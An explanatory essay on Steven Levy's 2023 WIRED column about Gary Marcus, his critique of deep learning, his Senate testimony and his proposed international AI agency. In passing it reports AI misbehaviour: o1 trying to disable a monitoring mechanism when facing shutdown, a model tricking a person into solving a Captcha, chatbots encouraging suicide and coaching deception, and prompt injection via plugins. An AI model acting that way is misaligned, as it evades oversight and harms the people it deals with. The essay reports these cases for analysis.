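# WIRED's 2023 column on Gary Marcus's turn from AI skeptic to advocate of regulation

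## The skeptic and the column, up to May 2023

"Gary Marcus Used to Call AI Stupid—Now He Calls It Dangerous" is a column by the technology journalist Steven Levy, which WIRED ran in the first week of May 2023. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, had argued for a decade that artificial intelligence was less impressive than its builders claimed. Now he was asking governments to restrain it. "This seems to court a contradiction," Levy wrote. In a Zoom interview, Levy asked him why, if the builders had exaggerated, AI was now so formidable that society must rein it in. Marcus replied that the systems were still "actually pretty dumb", but that power and intelligence are different, and people had suddenly begun to give these systems a lot of power.

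The column is short and chatty, and ends with a reader's question about Apple and an excerpt from Levy's 2015 story on Google Search. It appeared about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same week as the column, President Biden summoned the heads of the AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Levy attributes Marcus's prominence partly to this news. It had created "an instant demand for camera-ready experts", and Marcus had to fit the interview around an appearance on the TV show Morning Joe.

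Levy politely doubted Marcus's credentials, calling him an "unusual, though not unqualified" candidate for AI's spokes-expert. Marcus spent his 23 years at NYU in psychology, not computer science. He also co-founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, and sold it to Uber in 2016. Joyner, in *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (2017), credits him with launching Uber's AI lab, though he left within months. Levy thought working under Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, was a poor reference for somebody preaching responsibility. Marcus's background in psychology matters more to the argument than Levy's sketch suggests, because Marcus's case against the dominant kind of AI began as a dispute about how children learn language.

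### What Marcus had against deep learning

Deep learning means training networks of many simple numerical units on large amounts of data. The units sit in layers, and each connection between them has an adjustable strength. To teach a network to read handwritten digits, engineers feed it images with their correct labels. An algorithm compares the network's output with each label and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network labels most new images correctly too. The approach has dominated AI since about 2012, when such a network did strikingly well at recognising objects in photographs.

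A large language model (LLM) is a deep learning system trained to predict text. Given a passage, it produces a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. A likely continuation may be false, and when a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

Marcus's objection is older than any of these products. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) describes experiments he ran in 1997 and published the following year. He trained small networks on a very simple function, f(x) = x, where the output should equal the input. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one unit for each digit, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training examples were even. The networks correctly copied the even numbers from training and some new even numbers, but they failed on all the odd ones, returning 14 when given 15, for instance.

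The last binary digit of every even number is 0, so the output unit for that digit never had to switch on during training. The network learned to leave it off and turned 1111 (fifteen) into 1110 (fourteen). Adding units or layers did not help. In the network's defence, "copy the number but end it with 0" fits the even examples as well as "copy the number" does. Marcus would reply that people infer plain copying anyway. In a 1999 experiment he ran with colleagues, seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract rule from two minutes of unlabelled examples and applied it to entirely new material.

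Marcus says neural networks are good at interpolation, which is filling in the gaps between known examples, but bad at extrapolation, which is going beyond them. In a much later interview, Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'*, he described this as the difference between approximating a function and learning one.

The 2018 paper extends this to the larger networks of its day and lists ten of their limits, including that they need too much data, cannot tell causes from correlations, and are hard to inspect. Its evidence includes a test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang of sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. When Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. A system that played the Atari game Breakout at a high level broke down when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus concluded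 that the system had never acquired the concept of a paddle or a wall, only habits that worked in a narrow set of circumstances.

These were findings about particular systems, and he limited them to the time of writing by putting "thus far" in the headings of nine of the ten limits. He did not want anyone to give up deep learning. He compared it to a power screwdriver, useful but not the whole toolbox, and thought it lacked symbols.

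Marcus explained what he means by a symbol in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay for the science magazine Nautilus. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and symbol manipulation applies general rules to such codes whatever they stand for. In x = y + 2, for example, x is 14 when y is 12, and the rule works just as well when y is a number nobody has ever used before. Ordinary software runs on such operations, and so did most early AI. Marcus granted that symbolic programs had done poorly at recognising images and speech, which deep learning does well. He wanted hybrids of the two approaches, and he pointed out that AlphaGo, one of deep learning's most famous successes, already was one. DeepMind's Go-playing program combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves.

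By 2022 the debate was over whether hybrids were necessary or whether making the networks bigger would be enough. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in 2020 that language models improved in a regular way as they grew. Marcus objected that Kaplan's team had measured skill at predicting words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. He also argued that the regularity was only an observation and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He cited research from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. He also pointed to a 2021 competition at the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. The dungeon is new in every game, so players cannot rely on remembered positions.

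The bet against scale was the riskiest part of Marcus's case. The even-number experiment showed that certain small networks failed in a certain way, and nobody disputes the result. But it could not show how much of the world the training data would cover when a far larger network was trained on a vast amount of text.

### The quarrels with LeCun and Hinton

The leaders of deep learning did not take this kindly. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at NYU, debated Marcus in public, and Levy describes both men as gentlemanly on that occasion. Later they sniped at each other on Twitter, where LeCun refused one challenge with "I build stuff. You should try it sometimes." LeCun declined to comment for the column. Yet the two men had come to hold similar views on the value of LLMs. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in late March 2023, Marcus sided with LeCun's view that LLMs are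 an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

The disagreement with Hinton went deeper. Marcus writes in Nautilus that Hinton was himself trying to combine neural networks and symbols around 1990, then turned against the idea and never explained why. In a 2015 talk at Stanford, Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the imaginary substance that physicists once thought carried light. Marcus, who also spoke there, says that when he approached Hinton with a question at the coffee break, Hinton told him to go away. This is Marcus's side of a feud, and he speculates freely about Hinton's motives. He also poked fun at Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists, writing that six years later not one radiologist had lost a job to a machine.

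Levy found Hinton's side of the dispute on Hinton's university home page, which carried three swipes at Marcus. Levy thought Marcus was "clearly hurt", but Marcus answered, "It speaks to how concerned he is that people might take me seriously." Marcus also welcomed Hinton's departure from Google as a great development for responsible AI. His *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* compares their views. "I love symbols; he hates them," Marcus wrote, and Hinton believed that networks understand the world while Marcus did not, but both were deeply worried and their ideas about what to do were converging.

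### February 2023

Levy dates the change to February 2023, when Marcus decided the situation was alarming enough to take up most of his energy. Marcus told Levy he would eventually like to head a nonprofit devoted to making the most of AI and avoiding the worst.

Microsoft had just added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In the middle of the month the journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot, calling itself Sydney, behaved bizarrely. Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw it, and in *The rise and fall of Microsoft's new Bing* he cited precedents. Microsoft had pulled its earlier chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta's language model Galactica had lasted three days. Microsoft kept the Bing chatbot running but limited the length of conversations to prevent Sydney from reappearing, as Kahn reported in *ChatGPT's inaccuracies are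 causing real harm* (2023). Marcus thought the limit was a "risible" band-aid. In another post he asked what Microsoft had known about the chatbot's behaviour, and when, and left the conclusion to "readers, Congress and investors".

That spring Marcus rated his worry at 9 out of 10, up from 6 a year earlier, and said he thought about little else. His fears had "less to do with recent advances in technology per se" than with what he had lately observed about people. He had believed that the industry was growing up: Microsoft was publishing statements on responsible AI, and Google was holding back a chatbot that was not ready. Then ChatGPT took off, Microsoft saw a chance to win back the search business, and the companies became less cautious. In early March Microsoft said on the television programme 60 Minutes that it had solved Bing's problems in 24 hours. Marcus disagreed, writing that users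 could still easily trick the chatbot into producing misinformation.

So the "turn" in WIRED's headline is a change in Marcus's opinion of the companies. He insisted that his view of the machines had not changed, writing in *The Open Letter Controversy* that LLMs were still unreliable and still not close to AGI. The record mostly supports him. Levy's remark that Marcus's quibbling had been technical until "only months ago" slightly oversimplifies, since the 2022 essay already discusses a chatbot that spread falsehoods about vaccines and a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3 encouraged a supposed patient to commit suicide.

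But his priorities changed more than "I haven't changed" suggests. The section on risk in the 2018 paper is about hype. His largest fear then was that researchers would get stuck on a limited class of models, and he considered apocalyptic worries science fiction for the time being. The author's note under his newsletter changed too. In February 2023 it described him as "a skeptic about current AI" with a tiny bit of optimism left, and by the end of March it described him as "deeply, deeply concerned".

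### The letter he signed and the pause he wanted

At the end of March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter on AI. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes its call for all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the labs would not, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Levy writes that Marcus signed alongside Elon Musk and "dozens" of others, but the real number was much larger. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) reports more than 1,000 signatories in the first days, and by Marcus's count there were over 50,000 soon afterwards.

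Some critics in VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate* complained that the letter stirred up alarm about hypothetical dangers while neglecting present ones. Others said such a pause was unrealistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thought six months was far too short.

Marcus signed the letter even though he shared some of the objections to it. On the day he announced his signature, he asked how anyone would know that a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" when OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design. He also found the letter "too hypey" about how close AGI was. He told Marketplace that his concern was misinformation, which he feared would make a "train wreck" of the 2024 election.

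Marcus admitted to Levy that he did not really think a pause would make a difference, and that he had signed the letter mostly to stand with other critics of AI. In his own account, he saw no realistic chance that anyone would implement the moratorium, but he thought the letter had worked "at some level" because Congress had noticed it.

He preferred a pause on deployment. A month before the letter, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, had proposed a temporary ban on releasing such systems widely, while allowing research to continue. The ban would last until regulators had something like the rules for new medicines, with phased releases and a safety case for each system. A safety case is a developer's documented argument, open to outside reviewers, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. His preference follows from his view that the danger comes from putting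 unreliable software in front of millions of people, which makes a larger model in a laboratory less of a concern than the current one in a search engine.

Levy blurs this when he writes that Marcus wants governments to "hit the brakes on AI development", though he reports the preference correctly a few lines later. Levy himself adds that somebody would presumably have to force such a pause on the companies, because Microsoft and Google were competing so fiercely.

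### Levy's own opinions

Other parts of the column also express Levy's own views. Marcus told Levy he wanted an international agency for AI. Levy was guessing when he wrote that it would "presumably" check algorithms for bias and keep them from seizing power grids. He also doubted that the United States, Europe and China would ever cooperate on one, and referred sarcastically to their success on climate change.

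Levy concludes that discussion of what to do about AI is "healthy and necessary", but that the technology may well develop regardless of any measures people adopt. Seeing how quickly the public took up ChatGPT as a business tool, an entertainment and a confidant persuaded him that "scary or not, we want this stuff". He predicts that superintelligence, like other huge technological advances, will bring irresistible benefits. Five weeks earlier, Marcus had told his own readers that large language models had little to do with superintelligence.

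## Why Marcus says an unintelligent system can be dangerous

Marcus told Levy that "there's a difference between power and intelligence", condensing an argument from the essay on AI risk he had written in late March. In that essay, he called his fear "MAI risk", the risk from "Mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed, both in how many people use it and in how much of the world it can reach. He wrote that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world with only modest intelligence and too much access.

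The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. LLMs are unreliable.
2. People and companies are giving them reach and authority.
3. The harm a system can do depends on that power as well as on its intelligence.
4. So unreliable systems can do great harm.

This argument doesn't require AGI, so Marcus could fear the technology without changing his mind about it. But the argument establishes only that great harm is possible. Marcus imagined LLM-assisted terrorism leading to nuclear war or an engineered plague, then admitted that "we have no earthly idea" how likely this was. He had given a figure of 1% in a tweet and described it as a thought experiment.

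Marcus argues that people give chatbots too much authority, and his evidence is partly psychological. In Marchese's *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?* (2023), an interview for the New York Times Magazine, he recalled Eliza, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s that played a psychotherapist by matching keywords. Some people poured out their troubles to it. Marcus calls this weakness the "gullibility gap". He would worry less if everybody saw chatbots as a party trick, but people believe an answer from a search engine with Microsoft's name on it. Companies were also working to give language models control of other software. One start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any program.

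### Why reach matters

A more reliable chatbot can make more errors in total if people use it much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 100 million answers and 1% of them are wrong, which makes 1 million errors. Its successor is wrong only 0.1% of the time but is so popular that it gives 10 billion answers, which makes 10 million errors. Errors increase tenfold despite the lower error rate because use has grown a hundredfold.

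This leaves out how often people rely on an answer and how much harm each error does. A wrong release date for a film does little damage, but a wrong answer about drug interactions could kill someone. Reliance may also change over time. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that users understood they had to check models' answers, but he worried that they would do so less as the models got better. If users catch 90% of the first chatbot's errors and only half of the second's, they miss 100,000 errors from the first and 5 million from the second.

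The calculation also leaves out the benefits. The second chatbot gives 9.99 billion correct answers, and any popular encyclopedia would look harmful if judged only by its number of errors. Marcus told Marchese that nobody yet knew whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

### The model's own errors

Later in May, Marcus gave senators examples of the harms he feared, which could come about in four ways. The simplest is that the model makes a mistake that hurts someone. In his opening statement, *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus mentioned a law professor whom a chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The chatbot cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

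The professor was Jonathan Turley. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) traces the case to Eugene Volokh, a UCLA law professor studying who is responsible when chatbots produce falsehoods. Volokh asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotes. Three of the five examples appeared to be false. One placed Turley at Georgetown, where he did not work, and described a class trip to Alaska that never happened. When the Post's reporters repeated the query, the free version of ChatGPT refused to answer, but Bing repeated the accusation. Its sources included an article Turley had written about being falsely accused.

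Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) was more skeptical, suggesting that people might be prodding the chatbot into bad results and that some critics wanted a share of the attention ChatGPT was getting. Volokh's prompt did push the model to give five examples, but he had not asked about Turley, and a request for real examples is an ordinary search query.

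Harm is the weaker part of the case. A libel claim would probably need someone who reasonably believed the accusation and acted on it, and the Post's report mentions no such person. Turley still had reason to find the accusation "chilling", since there was no editor he could ask for a correction. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* later reported that ChatGPT broke when users asked it about Turley or another law professor.

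Marcus's other main example was a person's suicide, in which he said an open-source LLM "seems to have played a role." The Belgian newspaper La Libre broke the story in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). Its reporters interviewed the man's widow for two hours and read his conversations with the chatbot, which shared its name with Weizenbaum's program. The man, whom the paper called Pierre, was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. He had grown desperate about climate change and spent six weeks confiding in Eliza. The chatbot almost never contradicted him, and when he proposed to sacrifice himself so that AI could save the planet, it did nothing to stop him. Both questions that Marcus quoted to the Senate appear in the final exchange that La Libre printed.

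The conversation is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish. Pierre's widow was convinced that he would have lived without the chatbot, and so was a psychiatrist who had sometimes seen him. But his anxiety began about two years before his death. A year before he died, his wife urged him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. Marcus's "seems to have played a role" is about as much as the evidence supports. The Brussels Times' headline, *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, names the wrong product, though the article correctly names GPT-J, an open-source model.

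Two other newsrooms tested the app, Chai. *De Standaard*'s reporters posed as a depressed person, and the chatbot encouraged suicide without showing a warning, according to a translation posted as *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. Chai then added a message pointing users to help. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) found that the app would still produce dangerous material on request.

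One of Chai's founders also said, according to Vice, that the company had tuned the model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". A chatbot that flatters a despairing man and agrees with him may be working much as its makers tuned it to work. A reader of the *De Standaard* translation asked whether the model was too unreliable, as Marcus argues, or quite capable but aimed at the wrong goal. The second explanation seems at least as good. The case still supports Marcus's claim that companies were putting unsafe products in front of vulnerable people, but it is a poor example of a machine failing because it lacks intelligence.

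Marcus gave another example, a new system available to millions of children. It had coached someone posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. The incident revealed a missing safeguard but had no actual victim.

### Deliberate misuse

Marcus told the senators that the new systems would produce "persuasive lies" on an unprecedented scale, and that foreigners would use these lies to influence elections and insiders would use them to manipulate markets. His example, which he left out of his spoken opening statement, was a story written with GPT-4 about aliens manipulating the Senate. The story is good evidence that the model would write a conspiracy theory on request, but not that anyone would believe one.

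Other evidence from that spring was better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got Google's chatbot Bard to produce false or hateful material in 78 of 100 attempts, including a long message calling the Holocaust a hoax, the Post reported. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that LLMs would help criminals write phishing messages faster and imitate the style of particular people. At the hearing Marcus also cited a paper called *Interacting with Opinionated Language Models Changes User Views*. He feared that chatbots would shift people's opinions in ways that depended on their training data, even when nobody intended it.

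Altman largely agreed. He called the models' ability to persuade people one at a time through "interactive disinformation" one of his greatest concerns. He expected people to adapt, as they did after learning that photographs might be Photoshopped, though he thought this would be like Photoshop "on steroids".

Hallucination is not much of a handicap for a propagandist, who does not need the text to be true. Marcus told Marchese that the cost of misinformation was "going to zero".

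### Access to tools

By itself an LLM only produces text. A plugin connects it to another program, which can turn the text into a web search, a calculation or a booking. The developer describes what the program does, and the model calls the program when a user's request seems to need it. A model that can use tools like these to act, as well as answer, is called an agent.

Marcus testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT plugins a month after GPT-4, and that these "quickly led others" to develop Auto-GPT, which could use the internet and write source code. His chronology was inaccurate. OpenAI announced plugins on March 23, nine days after GPT-4, and opened them to a small group first. Auto-GPT appeared a week later and did not depend on plugins, since it used OpenAI's models through the company's paid interface for programmers.

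OpenAI itself described the danger in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which warned that tools could increase the harm from "mistaken or misaligned actions" and help people defraud others. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack the model that reads it. OpenAI therefore limited its own browsing plugin to retrieving pages and ran code on a machine cut off from the internet. It also argued that tools would make models more reliable, because a chatbot that can look things up has less need to guess.

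Auto-GPT was a less frightening example. It split a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked through them without waiting for instructions. It often got stuck in loops, and because it relied on its own feedback, its mistakes compounded. Someone told a version named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, but it only researched nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people. Marcus had said only that such programs "may well" have drastic consequences for security, and in May 2023 no incident supported this forecast.

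### Loss of trust in real evidence

People can dismiss real evidence as fake if machines can convincingly imitate it. Marcus said a prominent lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to accuse plaintiffs of making up legitimate evidence. He feared that juries would no longer know whom to believe. He predicted to Marchese that by the 2024 election people would reject whatever they disliked as AI-generated.

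Marcus offered the least evidence for this route of the four, a single remark from a lawyer he did not name. A demonstration at the hearing showed more clearly that the technology for it existed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words.

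People can lose trust even if no one makes a fake. A defendant can claim that a genuine recording is AI-generated, and jurors who know such recordings are possible might believe it. The claim becomes more plausible as the technology improves.

### How much the stupidity explains

In 2024 Marcus replied to the WIRED headline by saying that some of the danger stems from the stupidity. That is true of the accusation against Turley, where a more accurate model would have done no harm, and of an agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong files. It is much less true of mass persuasion and hacking, which require competence. Marcus's own March essay mentions a test that is alarming because the LLM succeeded in tricking a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

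"Stupid" can mean that a system has no dependable grasp of what is true, or that it is not much good at anything. Only the first meaning is compatible with the more serious misuse Marcus described. Software too unreliable for medical advice may still be adequate for fraud, which supports his argument. A patient needs nearly every answer to be right, while a fraudster who sends a million messages can profit if very few succeed. But the software has to succeed sometimes, and a more capable model would succeed more often.

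*The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 essay in Platformer by the technology journalist Casey Newton, divides critics into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp and associated Marcus with the first, though he conceded that Marcus did not exactly hold its view. Newton thought such critics were "staring at the floor" of what AI could do while engineers raised the ceiling. GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts Marcus once used to expose the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus replied that companies train new models on published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

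Newton argued that chatbots had become more honest and helpful while also causing more harm. He cited Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. The figure does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Newton also cited tests in which OpenAI's o1 model learned that it faced shutdown. It tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time, which only a fairly capable system could attempt.

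In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division into two camps a "false dichotomy". A stupid AI that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, he wrote, and a military could choose targets with an AI that hallucinates. He thought LLMs were "wildly overrated" and already dangerous, citing deepfakes and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing.

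In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the political scientist Dave Karpf draws a better distinction, between a technology that works as intended but has unexpected results at a larger scale and a flawed one that institutions build into critical systems anyway. His example of a flawed technology is ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to locate gunfire. Early critics assumed it worked and worried about surveillance. Police departments spent millions on it, but Karpf says its error rate was always too high. Because police used it, the losses were not limited to the company that made it.

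ShotSpotter is close to what Marcus meant by mediocre AI with power, and the example doesn't depend on where LLMs are heading. Newton's examples belong to Karpf's other category, and they matter more as models improve. Marcus told Newton's readers that he would bet a lot on LLMs running into diminishing returns, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it", and that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to prepare immediately.

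## What he asked governments to do, April to June 2023

On April 18, 2023, about two weeks before Levy's column, The Economist published *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, which Marcus wrote with Anka Reuel, a Stanford PhD student in computer science. They called for an International Agency for AI (IAAI), a global, neutral nonprofit with support from governments, large technology companies, universities, other nonprofits and the public. Marcus made the same appeal in a TED talk. He spent the next few weeks gathering collaborators and asked philanthropists for help.

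Marcus and Reuel began with the risks, then complained about the patchwork of national rules. Governments had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year, Italy had banned ChatGPT, and Britain planned to split oversight among several agencies. They argued that companies should want common rules too, because otherwise they might have to build a different model for each jurisdiction. Marcus later told senators that this could mean 190 expensive training runs. He was exaggerating, since a company can train one model and then adjust or restrict it for each country.

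### What the international agency would do

The IAAI would work on policy and technical tools together. An employer, for instance, can give ChatGPT a job candidate's entire file and ask for a judgment, and nobody can ensure the answer is unbiased. Marcus and Reuel called this an "off-label" use, borrowing the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose regulators have not approved. The agency would help decide what to do about such uses and develop ways to audit them. It would also measure how much misinformation there was and how much of it came from AI, work that companies might not find profitable. It would have experts on call to give quick advice when something like Auto-GPT appeared.

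Most of the agency's proposed work was research and advice. Levy introduced it as a possible enforcer of the deployment pause Marcus wanted, but Marcus and Reuel had not decided whether it would enforce anything. They offered two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the right to inspect nuclear facilities. The International Civil Aviation Organization has less power, since its member countries take its advice but make their own laws. In May, Marcus told the Senate that the world might need something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, for AI safety. He had first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017.

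Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* describes CERN as a research outfit, the ICAO as mainly a standards-setter and the IAEA as a "nuclear cop". A few willing countries could pay for a shared laboratory. Inspectors need access to sites whose owners may not want them there, so Levy's doubt that the United States, Europe and China would cooperate applies mostly to an agency that inspects. Setting standards can also be slow. The ICAO, founded in 1944, spent decades in discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules, while Marcus and Reuel thought there was little time to waste.

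The Reason Foundation, in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, objected to the whole idea. It mainly feared that the agency's experts would decide what counted as misinformation and governments would punish people for spreading it. It conceded that the IAAI itself would not impose penalties, but warned that a president who wanted to silence someone could cite the agency's findings as an outside authority. The foundation said this leads to "tyranny", which is a long way from anything Marcus and Reuel proposed. But they did want the agency to consider how to penalise the large-scale spread of misinformation, and they did not explain who would decide what was false, though even measuring misinformation requires someone to do so.

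The foundation also rejected the comparison with the IAEA, an organisation of governments with limited and measurable goals. Generative AI changes quickly, and many people use it for purposes that nobody can list in advance. The foundation wondered who would sign such an agreement and what inspectors would look at. One answer is to inspect the companies that make the models rather than the users. At the Senate hearing, Altman argued that international standards were workable because so few companies could build the leading models and the United States had power over those companies and the supply of chips.

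That summer, Reuel helped develop a version of this idea that would certify whole jurisdictions if they met minimum standards (Trager, Harack and Reuel, 2023). Countries in the scheme could refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join. This partly answers Levy, although the countries that control the chips would first have to agree among themselves.

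### Three answers for Senator Kennedy

On May 16 Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records a friendly hearing. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the senators to plead for regulation.

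Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to name two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day", and told Marcus to be specific. Marcus first asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines before they are sold. If a company wanted to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Kennedy called this a good one, though he wasn't sure he agreed. Marcus next asked for a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them. He also wanted research funding for trustworthy AI, including systems that could reason about what they were doing, because he thought current technology was bad at behaving ethically and honestly.

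His request for funding continued his long-standing criticism of deep learning, since a regulator could keep an unreliable chatbot off the market but not make it reliable.

Durbin asked which part of the government could handle this. Marcus said existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could do some of it, but the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation because there were so many risks to follow and so much work to coordinate. Durbin then asked how an international body could get authority over everyone involved in AI. "I think that's probably over my pay grade," Marcus replied. When Senator Chris Coons asked which international organisation should lead, Marcus said he was still working out his view. He thought the UN and UNESCO should be involved, and mentioned that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had been working on the question.

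He was candid about this, but the IAAI depended on the answer to Durbin's question. Altman then supported a global body, citing the IAEA as a precedent. Marcus writes in *Two models of AI oversight* that Altman had told him before the hearing that he liked the idea, and that he had replied, "terrific, you should tell the Senate", without expecting Altman to do it.

### Where the witnesses differed

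Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence and whether a new agency should oversee them. Altman agreed to both, and Marcus said "Absolutely" to the agency. The two men would have regulated different systems, though their answers sounded similar.

Altman wanted licences for models above a threshold of capability. The agency could take a licence away, and independent auditors would check that models met its safety standards. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be, Altman said the amount of computing used to build a model would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to look at abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind licences for the approach to AGI, not for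 what models could already do.

Marcus cared more about how many people would use a system. A company could deploy something to a million or even 10 million people, he said, and discover the risks before it reached 100 million or a billion. So a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users would need a review under Marcus's plan but might not need a licence under Altman's. Marcus's plan would ask little of a very powerful model kept inside a laboratory, which would need a licence under Altman's, and this left a gap for anyone worried about what a model might do before its release. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* partly supported Marcus's view, calling licensing especially insufficient if it covered only the most capable models.

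Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", which means rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI and, for high-risk uses, test their systems for bias and report the results. She told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, though some tools might need a licence. Existing regulators could act immediately, and she didn't want to slow them down. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency, she replied, "Oh, absolutely."

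Regulating AI by its use works well when a company has a known purpose for it. Montgomery pointed out that an employer who discriminates is already responsible, whether a person or an AI tool made the decision. This approach works less well for a general chatbot. Hirono noted that the same tool could write a joke or produce something like election fraud, and she didn't see how a law based on uses would distinguish between them.

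Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) later gave a better argument against a single regulator. AI has many applications, and many agencies already have authority over some of them, so a "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict their work. It recommended that companies report harmful incidents and that outside auditors check their claims, with government oversight, so that officials could learn about the risks without drastically expanding their own capacity. Marcus also wanted outside audits, but he thought somebody had to coordinate the agencies and find the gaps between them.

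### Capture and lawsuits

Toward the end of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley questioned whether an agency would work. He thought agencies usually ended up controlled by the industries they were supposed to watch, which is called regulatory capture. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, suggesting that Congress could give anyone harmed by generative AI the right to take the company to federal court.

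Marcus replied that this would make a lot of lawyers wealthy but would be too slow, since a case could take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was really slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it was. He did not want to rule out lawsuits but thought existing law had too many gaps. It might deal with an individual falsehood, for example, but not with a foreign government that produced billions of them. He also said it was unclear whether AI companies could claim protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley said Congress could easily settle that, and Marcus called it an important start.

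Marcus was right about the gaps. Someone defamed by a chatbot can sue, but when misinformation slightly damages everyone's trust in elections, it is hard to say who should sue. His complaint about speed was weaker. Hawley had argued that the threat of litigation was powerful in itself, and a company that fears a $100 billion judgment may become more careful long before any trial ends.

Marcus did not directly answer Hawley's question about regulatory capture, but he had raised the danger a little earlier. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus said the government might only appear to be doing something while imposing rules so burdensome that only the big companies could follow them.

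Drawing on his long career in law enforcement, Blumenthal warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" a new agency if it lacked enough money and scientific expertise. Marcus proposed that independent scientists examine systems before release and help the government hold the companies to account. This would help with expertise, but the agency would still have to resist political pressure.

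### How a review would work

Marcus gave more detail on June 13 in written answers to the senators, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). He compared his scheme to clinical trials and academic peer review. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. For a large release, the company would have to submit a safety case for evaluation by outside experts, who could demand more data or further safeguards. Auditors would keep checking the system after release. He wanted licences and watermarks for all deployed generative AI, so that people could trace harm back to its source. He also directed the senators to *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, the February essay in which he and Rempel Garner had proposed a pause on deployment.

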